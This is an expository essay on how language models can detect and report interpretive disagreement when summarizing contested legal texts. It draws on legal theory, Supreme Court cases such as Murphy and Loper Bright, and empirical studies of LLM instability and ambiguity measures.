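# How Language Models Should Represent Interpretive Disagreement When Summarizing Contested Legal Texts

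## Why legal texts have more than one reading

Statutes, constitutions and regulations use general words that people later apply to particular events, many of which the drafters did not foresee. Competent lawyers often disagree about what those words require. When a language model summarizes a law, it replaces the law's words with fewer and different ones, and the new wording can favor one side of a dispute that the reader has never heard of.

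A *reading* of a legal passage is a meaning that a competent lawyer could defend, together with its consequences for cases. A passage is *contested* when competent lawyers or courts now hold different readings that lead to different results. A question is *settled*, for a given jurisdiction and date, once a court or legislature with authority over it has answered it.

Most legal text usually causes no difficulty. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn said that litigated cases are about as typical of all disputes as homicidal mania or sleeping sickness is of normal life. Appellate opinions deal mainly with hard cases, so anyone who learns law from them could easily conclude that every clause is open to dispute.

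### The park, the truck and the ambulance

Legal theorists test their ideas on an invented rule that bans vehicles from a park. The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed it in 1958, and Lon Fuller of Harvard attacked it in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Schauer (2008) reconstructs the exchange in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and around it a "penumbra" of debatable ones. His list of debatable cases, reprinted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, included bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the airplane example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), where the Supreme Court held that a stolen airplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal theft statute.

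*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses everyday examples to distinguish two kinds of doubt about a word. A term is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Harmful", for instance, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and the interpreter has to pick. A term is *vague* if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Everyone knows what "tall" means, yet no particular height marks where it starts. Choosing a sense does not remove vagueness. "Tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more specific than "tall" but still has borderline cases.

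The word "vehicle" is both ambiguous and vague. Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The word is ambiguous because on one meaning that Schauer finds in the dictionary, a vehicle has to be a means of conveyance, so a thing that cannot move is at best a former vehicle. On another, a truck is still a vehicle after it stops working, which is why English has the phrase "disabled vehicle". The word is also vague, because even if everyone agrees on the first meaning, nobody can classify some cases between a tank with its parts welded solid, which is not a vehicle, and a truck with its keys removed, which probably is. A summary should treat the two problems differently. A writer can list the meanings of an ambiguous term, but for a vague term can only describe the clear cases on either side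 and the gray area between them. If Endicott (1997) is right that law cannot do without vague language and that some legal requirements are indeterminate as a result, better drafting will not eliminate the gray area.

American judges commonly use "ambiguous" for both conditions, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one the judge meant.

An ambulance on an emergency call is a harder example than the truck, because no word in the rule is unclear. An ambulance is a vehicle, yet almost nobody thinks the gatekeeper should turn it away. The law professor Richard Fallon argues that a reasonable listener takes the instruction to mean that vehicles are banned except in life-threatening emergencies, just as friends who hear "everyone is invited to the party" do not take "everyone" to mean the whole world. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?* accepts Fallon's result but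 rejects his explanation. It points out that a gatekeeper who let the ambulance in would be lying if he told the park's owner that evening that no vehicles had entered. It attributes the exception instead to the social practice of giving and taking instructions. The legal counterpart is a set of background defenses that statutes do not lightly override, which is why police can seize contraband without being guilty of drug possession.

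If Fallon is right, a faithful paraphrase of the rule includes the exception. If the critics are right, "no vehicles" is a complete paraphrase, and the exception belongs in a separate sentence about the surrounding law. Either way, a summary must not say that ambulances are banned. But a model can produce that sentence just by replacing the category "vehicles" with one of its members. The result is an *interpretive claim*, a statement about what a legal text means or requires, but it looks like a statement about what the text says.

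### Where disagreement starts

Some disputes arise from the wording of the text. Lawyers agree on the meaning of "replevin", which is purely a legal term, but "speech", "arms", "complaint" and "contract" have both an everyday meaning and a technical one, and the text seldom specifies which applies. Legislatures also write broadly. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for the US Congress, lists several reasons: drafters want to cover situations they cannot foresee, they leave details to an agency, they cannot get enough votes for more precise wording, or they never thought of the question.

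Other disputes start from a gap between a text's words and its purpose. Fuller imagined a station that bans sleeping to keep people from living there, and a passenger who nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. Schauer prefers this example to the truck because the passenger is physiologically asleep, so no definition of "sleep" avoids the conflict. New York's highest court faced a similar conflict in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), after Elmer Palmer killed the grandfather whose will named him as an heir. The majority and dissent agreed that the statute on wills, taken literally, gave Palmer the property. They disagreed about whether the literal meaning decided the case, and the majority ruled against Palmer.

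Provisions also conflict with each other. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a statute on temporary federal officials. One subsection gives three ways a person can become an acting officer. The next bars certain nominees from serving "notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)", which refers only to the first way. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, read the bar as covering all three. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, read it as covering only the first because the clause mentions only that one. Both opinions started from the text, as Brannon notes. Sometimes the conflicting rule lies outside the statute. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Court held that a ban on obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier.

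The most persistent source of disagreement about what a legal text means is the method used to interpret it. Two theories dominate in the United States, and both aim to be faithful to the legislature. *Textualists* hold that the words of a statute are the law because the legislature voted on those words. They see a statute as a compromise among people with different aims. An odd or incomplete provision may have been necessary to reach agreement, so a judge who changes it to serve some larger purpose undoes the compromise. Textualists therefore ask how a reasonable reader, familiar with the conventions of language and law, would have understood the words in context. Most give little or no weight to committee reports and floor speeches, because they worry that judges who look for unexpressed intentions will substitute their own.

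*Purposivists* argue that legislatures act to solve problems, so a judge serves the legislature best by asking what a reasonable legislator was trying to achieve and choosing the reading that advances that aim. They consult committee reports because these are one way legislators tell each other and the courts what a bill is for. Critics object that this approach lets judges follow their own preferences, but purposivists reply that evidence of purpose constrains judges more than the words alone do. Most purposivists today still start with the text and reject readings it cannot support.

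In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), the justices disagreed about how much a statute's purpose and legislative history should affect the reading of a single phrase. The federal statute, which covers the education of children with disabilities, lets a court award winning parents "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Parents who had won against their school district also wanted the fees of an expert who had helped them. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, found that the text did not even hint at expert fees, and he declined to let the statute's goals or legislative history override it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, relied on that history and on the statute's aim of guaranteeing these children a good public education. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but defended it as "legislatively the more likely".

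Few judges adhere strictly to either school. Brannon cites a survey of 42 federal appellate judges that described the prevailing approach as "intentional eclecticism", so a judge's label only partly predicts how that judge will read a text. Judges also differ on when a text is unclear, which matters a great deal for textualists because they consider outside evidence only when the text is ambiguous. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, quotes Justice Kagan's remark that some people find things clear where others still see "a lot of question marks", and reports Justice Kavanaugh's view that judges apply different thresholds.

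According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* (2021), theorists also disagree about whether the aim of interpretation is to find the linguistic meaning of the text, the best resolution of a dispute, or what the provision adds to the law. The disagreement over the ambulance is partly about which of these aims is right. Experts therefore differ on what a summary should cover if it is meant to explain "what the statute means."

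### Who can settle a reading

Anyone may interpret a statute. Open Casebook, a free law-school text, gives as examples a citizen working out whether some conduct is legal and a police officer deciding whether to make an arrest. The courts' readings are definitive, though Brannon notes that a court generally has the final word unless the legislature amends the law.

A ruling by one of the thirteen federal courts of appeals in the United States binds only the lower courts under it, so two courts of appeals can read the same statute in opposite ways until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. This happened with the expert fees in *Murphy*. In 2005, winning parents could recover those fees in New York but not in Illinois, under the same federal law.

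Schauer draws an analogy to baseball, where American League and National League umpires called different strikes from the same written rulebook before the two leagues began playing each other in the regular season. An umpire who used the other league's strike zone would have earned a reprimand, so an accurate account of what counted as a strike had to name the league. Much the same is now true of European privacy law. The United Kingdom kept the text of the General Data Protection Regulation when it left the European Union, but rulings that the EU's Court of Justice has issued since the end of 2020 bind courts in Dublin but not courts in London, which may choose whether to consider them.

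### Preambles

A *preamble* is introductory text that states reasons or aims. Its legal weight depends on the kind of document it introduces, but it is tempting to use in a summary because it is often the most readable part of a law.

Constitutions and statutes sometimes open a provision, or the whole text, with a statement of purpose. The most disputed American example is the Second Amendment, which begins "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and then protects the right of the people to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), Justice Scalia and four other U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the opening clause announces a purpose and does not grammatically limit the command that follows. They said the purpose and the command must be logically linked, so the opening clause can help resolve an ambiguity in the command, but can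 do no more. They read the Amendment as protecting an individual's right to keep a gun for lawful purposes such as self-defense at home. The four dissenters read it as protecting a right connected with militia service.

The dissenters' position in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) had support in earlier decisions. For decades, lower courts had routinely dismissed challenges to gun laws by citing *United States v. Miller* (1939), in which the Supreme Court saw no relationship between a short-barreled shotgun and a militia. A summary of the Second Amendment that was sound in 2005 was out of date by 2008, though the text had not changed. Because *Heller* interprets the Constitution, Congress cannot reverse it with an ordinary statute. After retiring, Justice Stevens, the lead dissenter, called for a constitutional amendment to repeal the Second Amendment.

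In European Union law, the preamble consists of numbered paragraphs called recitals. EUPATI's *Recital (EU)*, a glossary entry from a patient-education program, describes them as reasons for the operative provisions, introduced by the word "whereas" and free of normative language. Recitals do not bind in the way the articles do, but they affect how the Court of Justice reads the articles. The Court interprets legislation largely by its purpose and looks for that purpose in the recitals, as it did in *Ziolkowski* (2011), a case on the residence rights of EU citizens. It has also held that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article. Readers can disagree when a recital mentions something that no article repeats, as in the dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation grants a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

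US federal agencies write another sort of preamble. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules, requires each new rule to come with a concise general statement of its basis and purpose. In practice, the preamble to a major rule can fill hundreds of pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, with the agency's account of the problem, replies to public comments and reasons for rejecting alternatives. Only the rule goes into the permanent code of regulations. Courts use the preamble to judge what the agency meant and whether it reasoned properly, but they do not treat it as the rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a preamble in which the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its labeling rules displaced certain state lawsuits. Because the preamble comes first and may be many times longer than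 the rule, a model that gives every page equal weight will mostly summarize the agency's argument for the rule.

### One best meaning

An agency's preamble usually also explains how the agency reads the statute that gives it power. For forty years that explanation could decide a case. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a clean-air rule that let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source". The Court applied a two-step test. If Congress had directly addressed the precise question, its answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on that question, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, including one the judges would not have reached themselves. Under later cases, an agency could even displace a court's earlier reading, unless that court had found the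 statute unambiguous.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries regulation. The ruling relied on a sentence in the Administrative Procedure Act that directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that courts must use their own judgment because every statute, however impenetrable it looks, has a "single, best meaning". Courts can no longer accept an agency's reading merely because it is permissible, since "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Justice Kagan's dissent defended the older presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute an agency administers, it wants the agency to fill it. The majority replied that many ambiguities, perhaps most, are unintentional and delegate no authority. The Regulatory Review's *The End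 of the Chevron Era* (2024) reports that the majority saw the decision as an end to judicial abdication, while the dissenters saw it as a judicial power grab. The overturned precedent had appeared in more than 18,000 federal opinions.

Agencies kept some of their influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) says that courts must now exercise independent judgment. They may still draw on an agency's experience, especially where the agency adopted its reading when the statute was new and has kept it since. Some statutes expressly let an agency define a term, or use elastic words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute may be that the agency has a choice, and the court's job is then to enforce the limits of that choice. Older rulings that upheld particular agency actions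 under *Chevron* also stand, including the one that upheld the clean-air rule.

The phrase "single, best meaning" describes what a court must find when it decides a case. Before then, lawyers on both sides can defend different readings as the best one, so a summary should not treat every statute as though it had only one. The majority in *Loper Bright* acknowledged that judges may differ over whether a given statute is ambiguous, and the justices themselves disagreed about the best meaning of the sentence about "questions of law". The decision did change how a summarizer should present an agency's view. Under *Chevron*, an agency's reading came close to a statement of the law wherever the text was unclear. Now it is the position of one well-informed participant, unless Congress delegated the choice to the agency or a court has already upheld the reading. A model trained on decades of opinions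 written under *Chevron* may still give agency readings the weight they had under the old rule.

### Summarizing, deciding and answering

A court cannot leave the question open. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1821 that judges must decide a case properly before them "with whatever doubts". The court picks a reading for one set of facts and explains its reasons in a signed opinion, alongside any dissent. The losing party can often appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that a model's output usually lacks these safeguards, that the same system serves a vast number of users, and that its confident prose encourages them to treat the output as final. They worry about "ambiguity collapse", in which a model gives only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones.

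Answering a question about a legal text is a narrower task than summarizing it, because the person asking supplies facts and identifies the relevant words. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", a phrase from a state law. The district knew which phrase mattered and could check any book the model flagged. A good answer can also be conditional or include a question about the facts.

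Someone who writes a summary has no dispute to resolve and often doesn't know who will read it or why. The writer must leave things out, and because people tend to read a summary instead of the original, they can't notice what is missing. A small change in wording can determine which reading of the fee provision in *Murphy* a summary conveys. "Parents who win can recover their costs" would lead most families to expect the expert's bill to be covered, which was Justice Breyer's reading. "Parents who win can recover their lawyers' fees" conveys Justice Alito's. In 2005, each sentence would have been right in some states and wrong in others, and parents could not have learned this from either one. Since 2006, the first has been wrong nationwide, and a family that relied on it could hire an expert it cannot afford.

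## Recognizing that a text is contested

Parents, and anyone summarizing the law for them, could learn only from conflicting court rulings that the fee provision in *Murphy* was in dispute. But many provisions have never reached an appeals court, and a language model asked for a summary may have only the text. The model needs a way to identify which passages competent lawyers would disagree about.

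Language models can't borrow a test for ambiguity from judges, because judges don't have one. In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018) calls it a "simple but very troubling truth" that no definitive guide exists for deciding whether statutory language is clear or ambiguous.

Garner argues in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement does not by itself establish ambiguity. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that judges should learn from each other's votes only when they share parts of an interpretive framework. These are fair objections to calling a text ambiguous, a label that can allow a judge to consult legislative history or favor a criminal defendant. They matter less to a summarizer, because when two courts reach opposite results by reading a statute with different methods, the people it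 covers still can't be sure what it requires.

A summarizer therefore has to detect disagreement. Researchers have looked for it by asking directly whether a text is unclear, asking one model the same question many times, polling several models, and applying the text to concrete cases.

### Asking directly

Federal law sets a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance containing a detectable amount" of LSD. One defendant had distributed 50 milligrams of the drug, sprayed onto blotter paper. The drug and paper together weighed five grams, so the minimum applied only if the paper counted as part of the "mixture or substance."

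Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani put problems like this one to nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). They noticed that "this statute is ambiguous" can mean that the speaker is unsure how to read it, or that readers as a group would disagree, however certain each of them feels. When they asked whether a statute was ambiguous as applied to some facts, the answers depended heavily on which side the student wanted to win, and students with strong preferences were much less likely to see any ambiguity. That bias disappeared when they asked whether other readers would agree about the meaning. The abstract and part of the debate that followed appear in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010).

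Their explanation is that people hear "is it ambiguous?" as "how sure do you feel?", and people who want one side to win tend to feel sure. Asking people about other readers makes them consider what someone without their preferences would say.

*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011), a follow-up with more than 1,500 students, shows how large the effect can be. The researchers told students to set policy aside and asked them which side's reading of a statute was better. One problem was whether "knowingly" in a child pornography law applied to the age of the person filmed. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fit the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the researchers asked other students which reading *ordinary readers of English* would choose, the corresponding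 figures were 37% and 40%.

Rewording the question does not always reduce the effect of preferences so much. Farnsworth and colleagues recorded students' preferences and readings on four-point scales. Across all their cases, each one-point shift in preference toward the government moved students' own reading by about 0.53 points in the same direction, and their estimate of ordinary readers by about 0.21. In a problem about whether "a reasonable attorney's fee" includes payments to experts, nearly the same dispute as in *Murphy*, the shift in their estimate of ordinary readers was 0.26. Asking what the drafters intended helped little. Asking students to predict a court's ruling did not help either, because they tended to predict the outcome they wanted. Prompts that ask a model how a court would interpret a text may have the same problem.

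William Eskridge of Yale criticized the 2010 study for asking which reading is "better," which he said invites people to bring in their values. Judge Frank Easterbrook objected that the students saw the clause in isolation. The LSD statute set separate penalties for pure and diluted PCP but used the weight of the whole mixture for other drugs, which suggested that the paper carrying the LSD counted toward its weight. By Easterbrook's account, every appeals judge and Supreme Court justice who heard the case found the statute ambiguous even with this context, while many first-year students thought it was clear. A lay reader's confidence is therefore weak evidence that lawyers agree.

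Scher tried a version of the direct question on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The test used eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided between January 2023 and January 2025. For each case, Scher wrote a yes-or-no question about the disputed words, had another model paraphrase it 100 ways, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer each version with a number from 0 (no) to 100 (yes).

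Scher calculated each score from the model's probabilities instead of using the number it printed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and OpenAI's interface can report the highest ones. Scher took the five most probable numbers and averaged them, weighted by probability. If the model put 70% on "100" and 30% on "0", the score was 70, although any single reply would have looked completely certain. Scher treated the text as clear if scores were near 0 or 100, and as ambiguous if they were scattered or near the middle.

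| Case | Disputed words | Judges' view | GPT-4 Turbo's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | Scattered, average 66 |
| *M&T Farms* | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | Average 98 |
| *Gonzales* | "function or duty" | Divided | Nearly all 100 |
| *Paulson* | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Divided | Overwhelmingly "yes" |
| *Trumbull* | "large capacity magazine" | Divided | All 100 |
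| *Leuthauser* | "investigative or law enforcement officers" | Clear | Scattered, average 32 |
| *Toledo* | "charged with" | Clear | Scattered, average 43 |
| *Scheu* | "abduct" | Clear | Average 99 |

The model's classification differed from the majority's in four cases: *Leuthauser*, *M&T Farms*, *Toledo* and *Trumbull*. The results are worse for a summarizer than the 50% agreement rate suggests, because the method flagged only one (*Buero*) of the five texts in which at least one judge found ambiguity. It also flagged two of the three texts that the whole panel thought clear. GPT-4 Turbo was close to certain in all three cases where the judges disagreed about clarity, and in *Paulson* it was close to certain of the reading that the majority rejected.

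Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate. For four out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. Scher also chose only cases in which the court had ruled explicitly on ambiguity and the outcome depended on it, so they are not typical legal text.

Some of the errors are still instructive. In *Leuthauser* the statute covers officers empowered "to execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests", and Scher thinks the model read "or" as "and". No judge on the panel saw two readings, so the model's wavering came from a mistake. In *Toledo* the question was about "charged with" in an extradition treaty, but the prompt left out the rest of the treaty, which the court had used to settle the meaning. In *Trumbull* the question was whether a pistol loaded with 17 rounds qualified. A firm yes does not settle whether a magazine that holds 12 is "large".

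Supplying the full document helps with the kind of error in *Toledo* but does not eliminate it. Scher describes an experiment in which Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman gave models an entire loan agreement. The models concluded that it clearly ruled out early repayment, although a court had held that the agreement was ambiguous on that point.

### Asking the same model many times

Asking a model the same question twenty times may reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not show. But some variation in the answers is by design, because a setting called *temperature* controls how often the model picks a less probable word. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable word and give the same answer every time.

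Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each party, and to change the names so that the models being tested would not recognize the case. They then asked three models, all since superseded, which party should win. They put each question to each model 20 times, in identical words and at temperature zero, and called a model *unstable* on a question if any of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

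Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The cause is uncertain because the companies keep their systems private. One possible explanation is that computers round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, which could change the answer when the decision is close.

These questions had all divided a panel of judges, so a model that gives the same answer each time misses the disagreement. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it on 447 of 500 questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 248. Most users would prefer a more consistent model, but it would be worse at detecting disagreement. The study included no easy questions for comparison, so we can't tell from it how often models also change their answers when the law is clear.

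The three models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. So the question has some influence, but most of the instability is specific to the model. These correlations may understate the question's influence because every item was a hard case. A set that mixed settled and contested questions could produce higher correlations.

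Making more calls also increases the chance of seeing a model's minority answer. If the model gives that answer 5% of the time, it will appear at least once in 20 calls about 64% of the time, but in five calls only about 23% of the time. Paraphrasing the question, as Scher did, exposes more variation, but some of it will come from differences in wording that are legally irrelevant. According to Scher, the law professor Jonathan Choi tried more than 2,000 small variations of one legal question on GPT-4o, and the model was sometimes completely confident in one answer and sometimes in its opposite.

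Contradictory answers are still worth keeping. A legal expert who read pairs of them for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of the answers, which differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. In one question, the issue was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than the state's interest required, and the models upheld the restriction or struck it down depending on how they applied that standard. A model that contradicts itself this way has drafted an argument for each side, and a researcher can check whether any court has accepted either one.

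### Polling a panel of models

Since most instability comes from the individual model, an obvious remedy is to ask several. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) presents a way to measure how much the models disagree. The study used 56 rules, rather than statutes, adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote to govern its model Claude. One rule required responses to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

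The measure is Shannon entropy, a standard gauge of how spread out a set of answers is. For each possible answer, take the share *p* of the panel that gave it, multiply *p* by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

When all five models agree, *p* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. A four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. An even split would give 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

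For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel failed to reach consensus in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including one that required responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", it failed in more than 85%. But a single dissenting model was enough to break consensus, so one weak model could account for many of these failures.

He et al. tried to reduce entropy by rewriting the rules. They also tried telling every model to follow one of 12 interpretive strategies, most of them borrowed from the maxims judges use to read statutes. These instructions generally made the panel more consistent, though the effect varied by rule. Without instructions, all five models tended to favor broad readings over narrow ones.

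Lowering entropy this way would be a mistake for a summarizer. Suppose the panel splits over the fee provision in *Murphy*. An instruction to read narrowly might well produce a unanimous answer, but it would do so by adopting Justice Alito's method and dropping Justice Breyer's reading, and the summary would lose the split it needed to report. Gur-Arieh et al. warn about the same collapse in a single model. He et al. accept that drafters sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule open, but they worry that a system for training AI has no appeals court to control the result. Wanting less disagreement is reasonable for someone who must train a model on consistent judgments, but someone describing a law to the public has to report the disagreement that exists.

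Some splits on a panel are mistakes, like the misread "or" in *Leuthauser*, rather than legitimate differences of opinion. One way to tell them apart is to supply more context and ask again. A split that disappears once the models see the statute's definitions was probably an error. Research on ordinary language has found that many disagreements among human annotators persist even with more context and more annotators, which suggests that the sentences support several interpretations.

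The interpretive instructions that He and colleagues used for another purpose can also help identify why a text is contested. A researcher can run the panel once with an instruction to read the text narrowly and once with an instruction to read it in light of its purpose. If the answers reverse, the dispute is probably about interpretive method, and the researcher can look for textualist and purposivist opinions on the point.

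A panel of models can exaggerate disagreement about a text, and even a unanimous panel is only modest evidence that the text is clear. In Choi's tests, as Scher reports them, eight models answering the same questions about ordinary meaning had an agreement score of just 0.051, compared with 0.285 for 1,007 human respondents. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested chose the same party as one another 70% to 79% of the time, but matched the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time. Similar training data may have given the models the same tendencies, or the five-paragraph summaries may have tilted each question toward one party.

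### Applying the text to cases

All of these methods depend on the question that someone thought to ask. A person thinking about cars will say that a ban on vehicles is clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces DELTA, which defines a rule's ambiguity as the amount of disagreement about how it applies to a set of concrete cases.

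For each case, raters say whether the rule permits the conduct and whether it prohibits it. The answers need not be opposites. For example, a classroom policy that bars students from using AI for homework doesn't clearly prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself, but doesn't expressly permit it either. DELTA therefore combines each rater's two answers into one score. "Permits" and "does not prohibit" score 1, the reverse scores 0, and yes to both or no to both scores ½.

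Let *m* be the average over all raters, which serves as the probability that a randomly chosen rater will give a favorable verdict. Two independently chosen raters conflict if the first is favorable and the second is not, with probability m(1 − m), or the other way around, with the same probability. Together that makes 2m(1 − m). This is never more than ½, its value when opinion is evenly divided, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a scale from 0 to 1:

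case score = 4m(1 − m)

Suppose 30 raters consider whether the park's ban on vehicles permits Fuller's military truck on its pedestal, and 21 say it does and 9 say it does not. Then *m* is 0.7, two random raters disagree 42% of the time, and the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84.

A very different situation can produce the same score. Suppose 12 raters say the rule permits the truck, and the other 18 say it neither permits nor prohibits it. Each of the 18 counts as ½, so *m* is (12 + 9)/30, which is again 0.7, and the score is again 0.84, even though no rater thinks the truck is banned. A summary should say in the first situation that readers disagree, and in the second that the rule may not address the question. A user can tell the two situations apart because the score is the sum of a part that comes from undecided raters and a part that comes from differences between raters. These parts are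 0 and 0.84 in the first example, and 0.60 and 0.24 in the second.

A rule's DELTA score is the average of its case scores. If all 30 raters agree that the rule bans an ordinary car, that case scores 0, and if they split evenly over a bicycle, that case scores 1. With a third case scoring 0.84, the average is 0.61. Adding seven more ordinary cars as test cases lowers the average to 0.18, though the rule is exactly as unclear as before. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the scores as fit only for comparing rules tested on the same cases with the same raters. A summarizer should keep the individual case scores because they show which cases people disagree about.

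Hiring 30 people for every provision is impractical, so Dong and colleagues also built a version that uses language models in their place. GPT-5 generates cases by taking two competing rules and looking for facts that would comply with one and violate the other. It also generates the raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, writes a paragraph about each rater's values and concerns and then answers as that rater. Without that paragraph, the simulated raters gave too narrow a range of answers.

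To check the simulation, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to precise legal tests for incitement, and paired them with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, balanced among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The rankings of policies by simulated and human disagreement had a moderate correlation of 0.48, but with only 20 policies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75. The study also covered only campus speech, so the correlation may not hold for other areas such as tax law.

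Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 did much worse. So did asking it to imagine how far people with diverse viewpoints would disagree in plausible situations, which is close to the wording that helped Farnsworth's students. Wording that helps people put aside their preferences apparently doesn't help a model reliably judge how others will read a text. Dong and colleagues also tested a second set of policies, some written to sound clear but divide people and others to sound vague but unite them. The direct ratings ranked these in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The researchers designed the set to expose this weakness, and they acknowledge that someone could design another to defeat their own method.

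Direct ratings may do better when someone breaks the question into specific parts. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal (2026), who had a model score prediction-market contracts against a hand-built checklist for clarity. About three times in four, the scores correctly identified which of two contracts later ended in a dispute. This evidence is unusual because it concerns disputes that actually happened. But each field of law would need its own checklist.

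DELTA has two further weaknesses when the text is a statute. First, its human benchmark came from the general public, but a text is contested in the relevant sense only if competent lawyers disagree about it. Second, its simulated raters represent people with a stake in the outcome. Farnsworth and colleagues found that such people read a text in their own favor even when told not to, so a high score may partly reflect disagreement about policy. Replacing the activist and the administrator with lawyers who follow different interpretive methods would suit statutes better, but these simulated lawyers would need to be checked against human ones.

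### A combined procedure

The methods fail in different ways, so a sensible procedure uses each where it is most reliable. The following sequence is a proposal based on the results above.

1. **Look for rival readings.** Give the model the whole statute, including its definitions, and ask for the best case that a competent lawyer could make for a second reading of each important provision. Don't ask whether the provision is ambiguous, and don't treat a confident answer as evidence of clarity.
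2. **Write cases that separate the readings.** For each pair, ask for realistic facts on which they give different results. If repeated attempts produce none, the difference is probably one of wording and the summary can ignore it.
3. **Put the cases to several models from different developers.** Ask both whether the text permits the conduct and whether it prohibits it, in several paraphrases. Ten cases, five models and four paraphrases make 200 calls for each provision, before any repeats.
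4. **Sort the disagreements.** A model that contradicts itself while the others hold steady is weak evidence. A split that survives added context is better evidence. If the split follows the instruction to read narrowly or for purpose, record that it concerns method, and if most answers are "neither", record that the text may be silent.
5. **Set the threshold on known examples.** Run the same steps on provisions that courts have settled and on others that divide them now. Without both kinds, nobody can tell how many of the flags are false or how many disputes the procedure misses.
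6. **Check every flag against legal sources** before it reaches the summary.

Step 5 matters because contested provisions are a minority of all provisions. If a code has 1,000 provisions and 50 are contested, a detector that catches 80% of the contested ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 40 real disputes and 95 false ones, so about seven flags in ten will be wrong. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more disputes but raise the share of wrong flags. At the extreme, a detector that treated any ambiguity as a dispute could flag nearly everything. *Ambiguity Is Ambiguous* (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, 2009) quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Dean v. United States* that "most statutes are ambiguous to some degree". The Court therefore required a "grievous" ambiguity before it would give a defendant the benefit of the doubt, but as the post points out, it did not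 say how much ambiguity is grievous.

A summary that misses a dispute can leave a family with an unexpected bill, such as the expert's fee in *Murphy*. Reporting a dispute where none exists also does harm, but this is easier to overlook because caution looks responsible. In *Leuthauser*, the Ninth Circuit held that airport screeners count as officers whose intentional wrongs can make the federal government liable. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to that question were inconsistent. A summary that presented the question as unsettled could discourage a traveler in California from bringing a valid claim.

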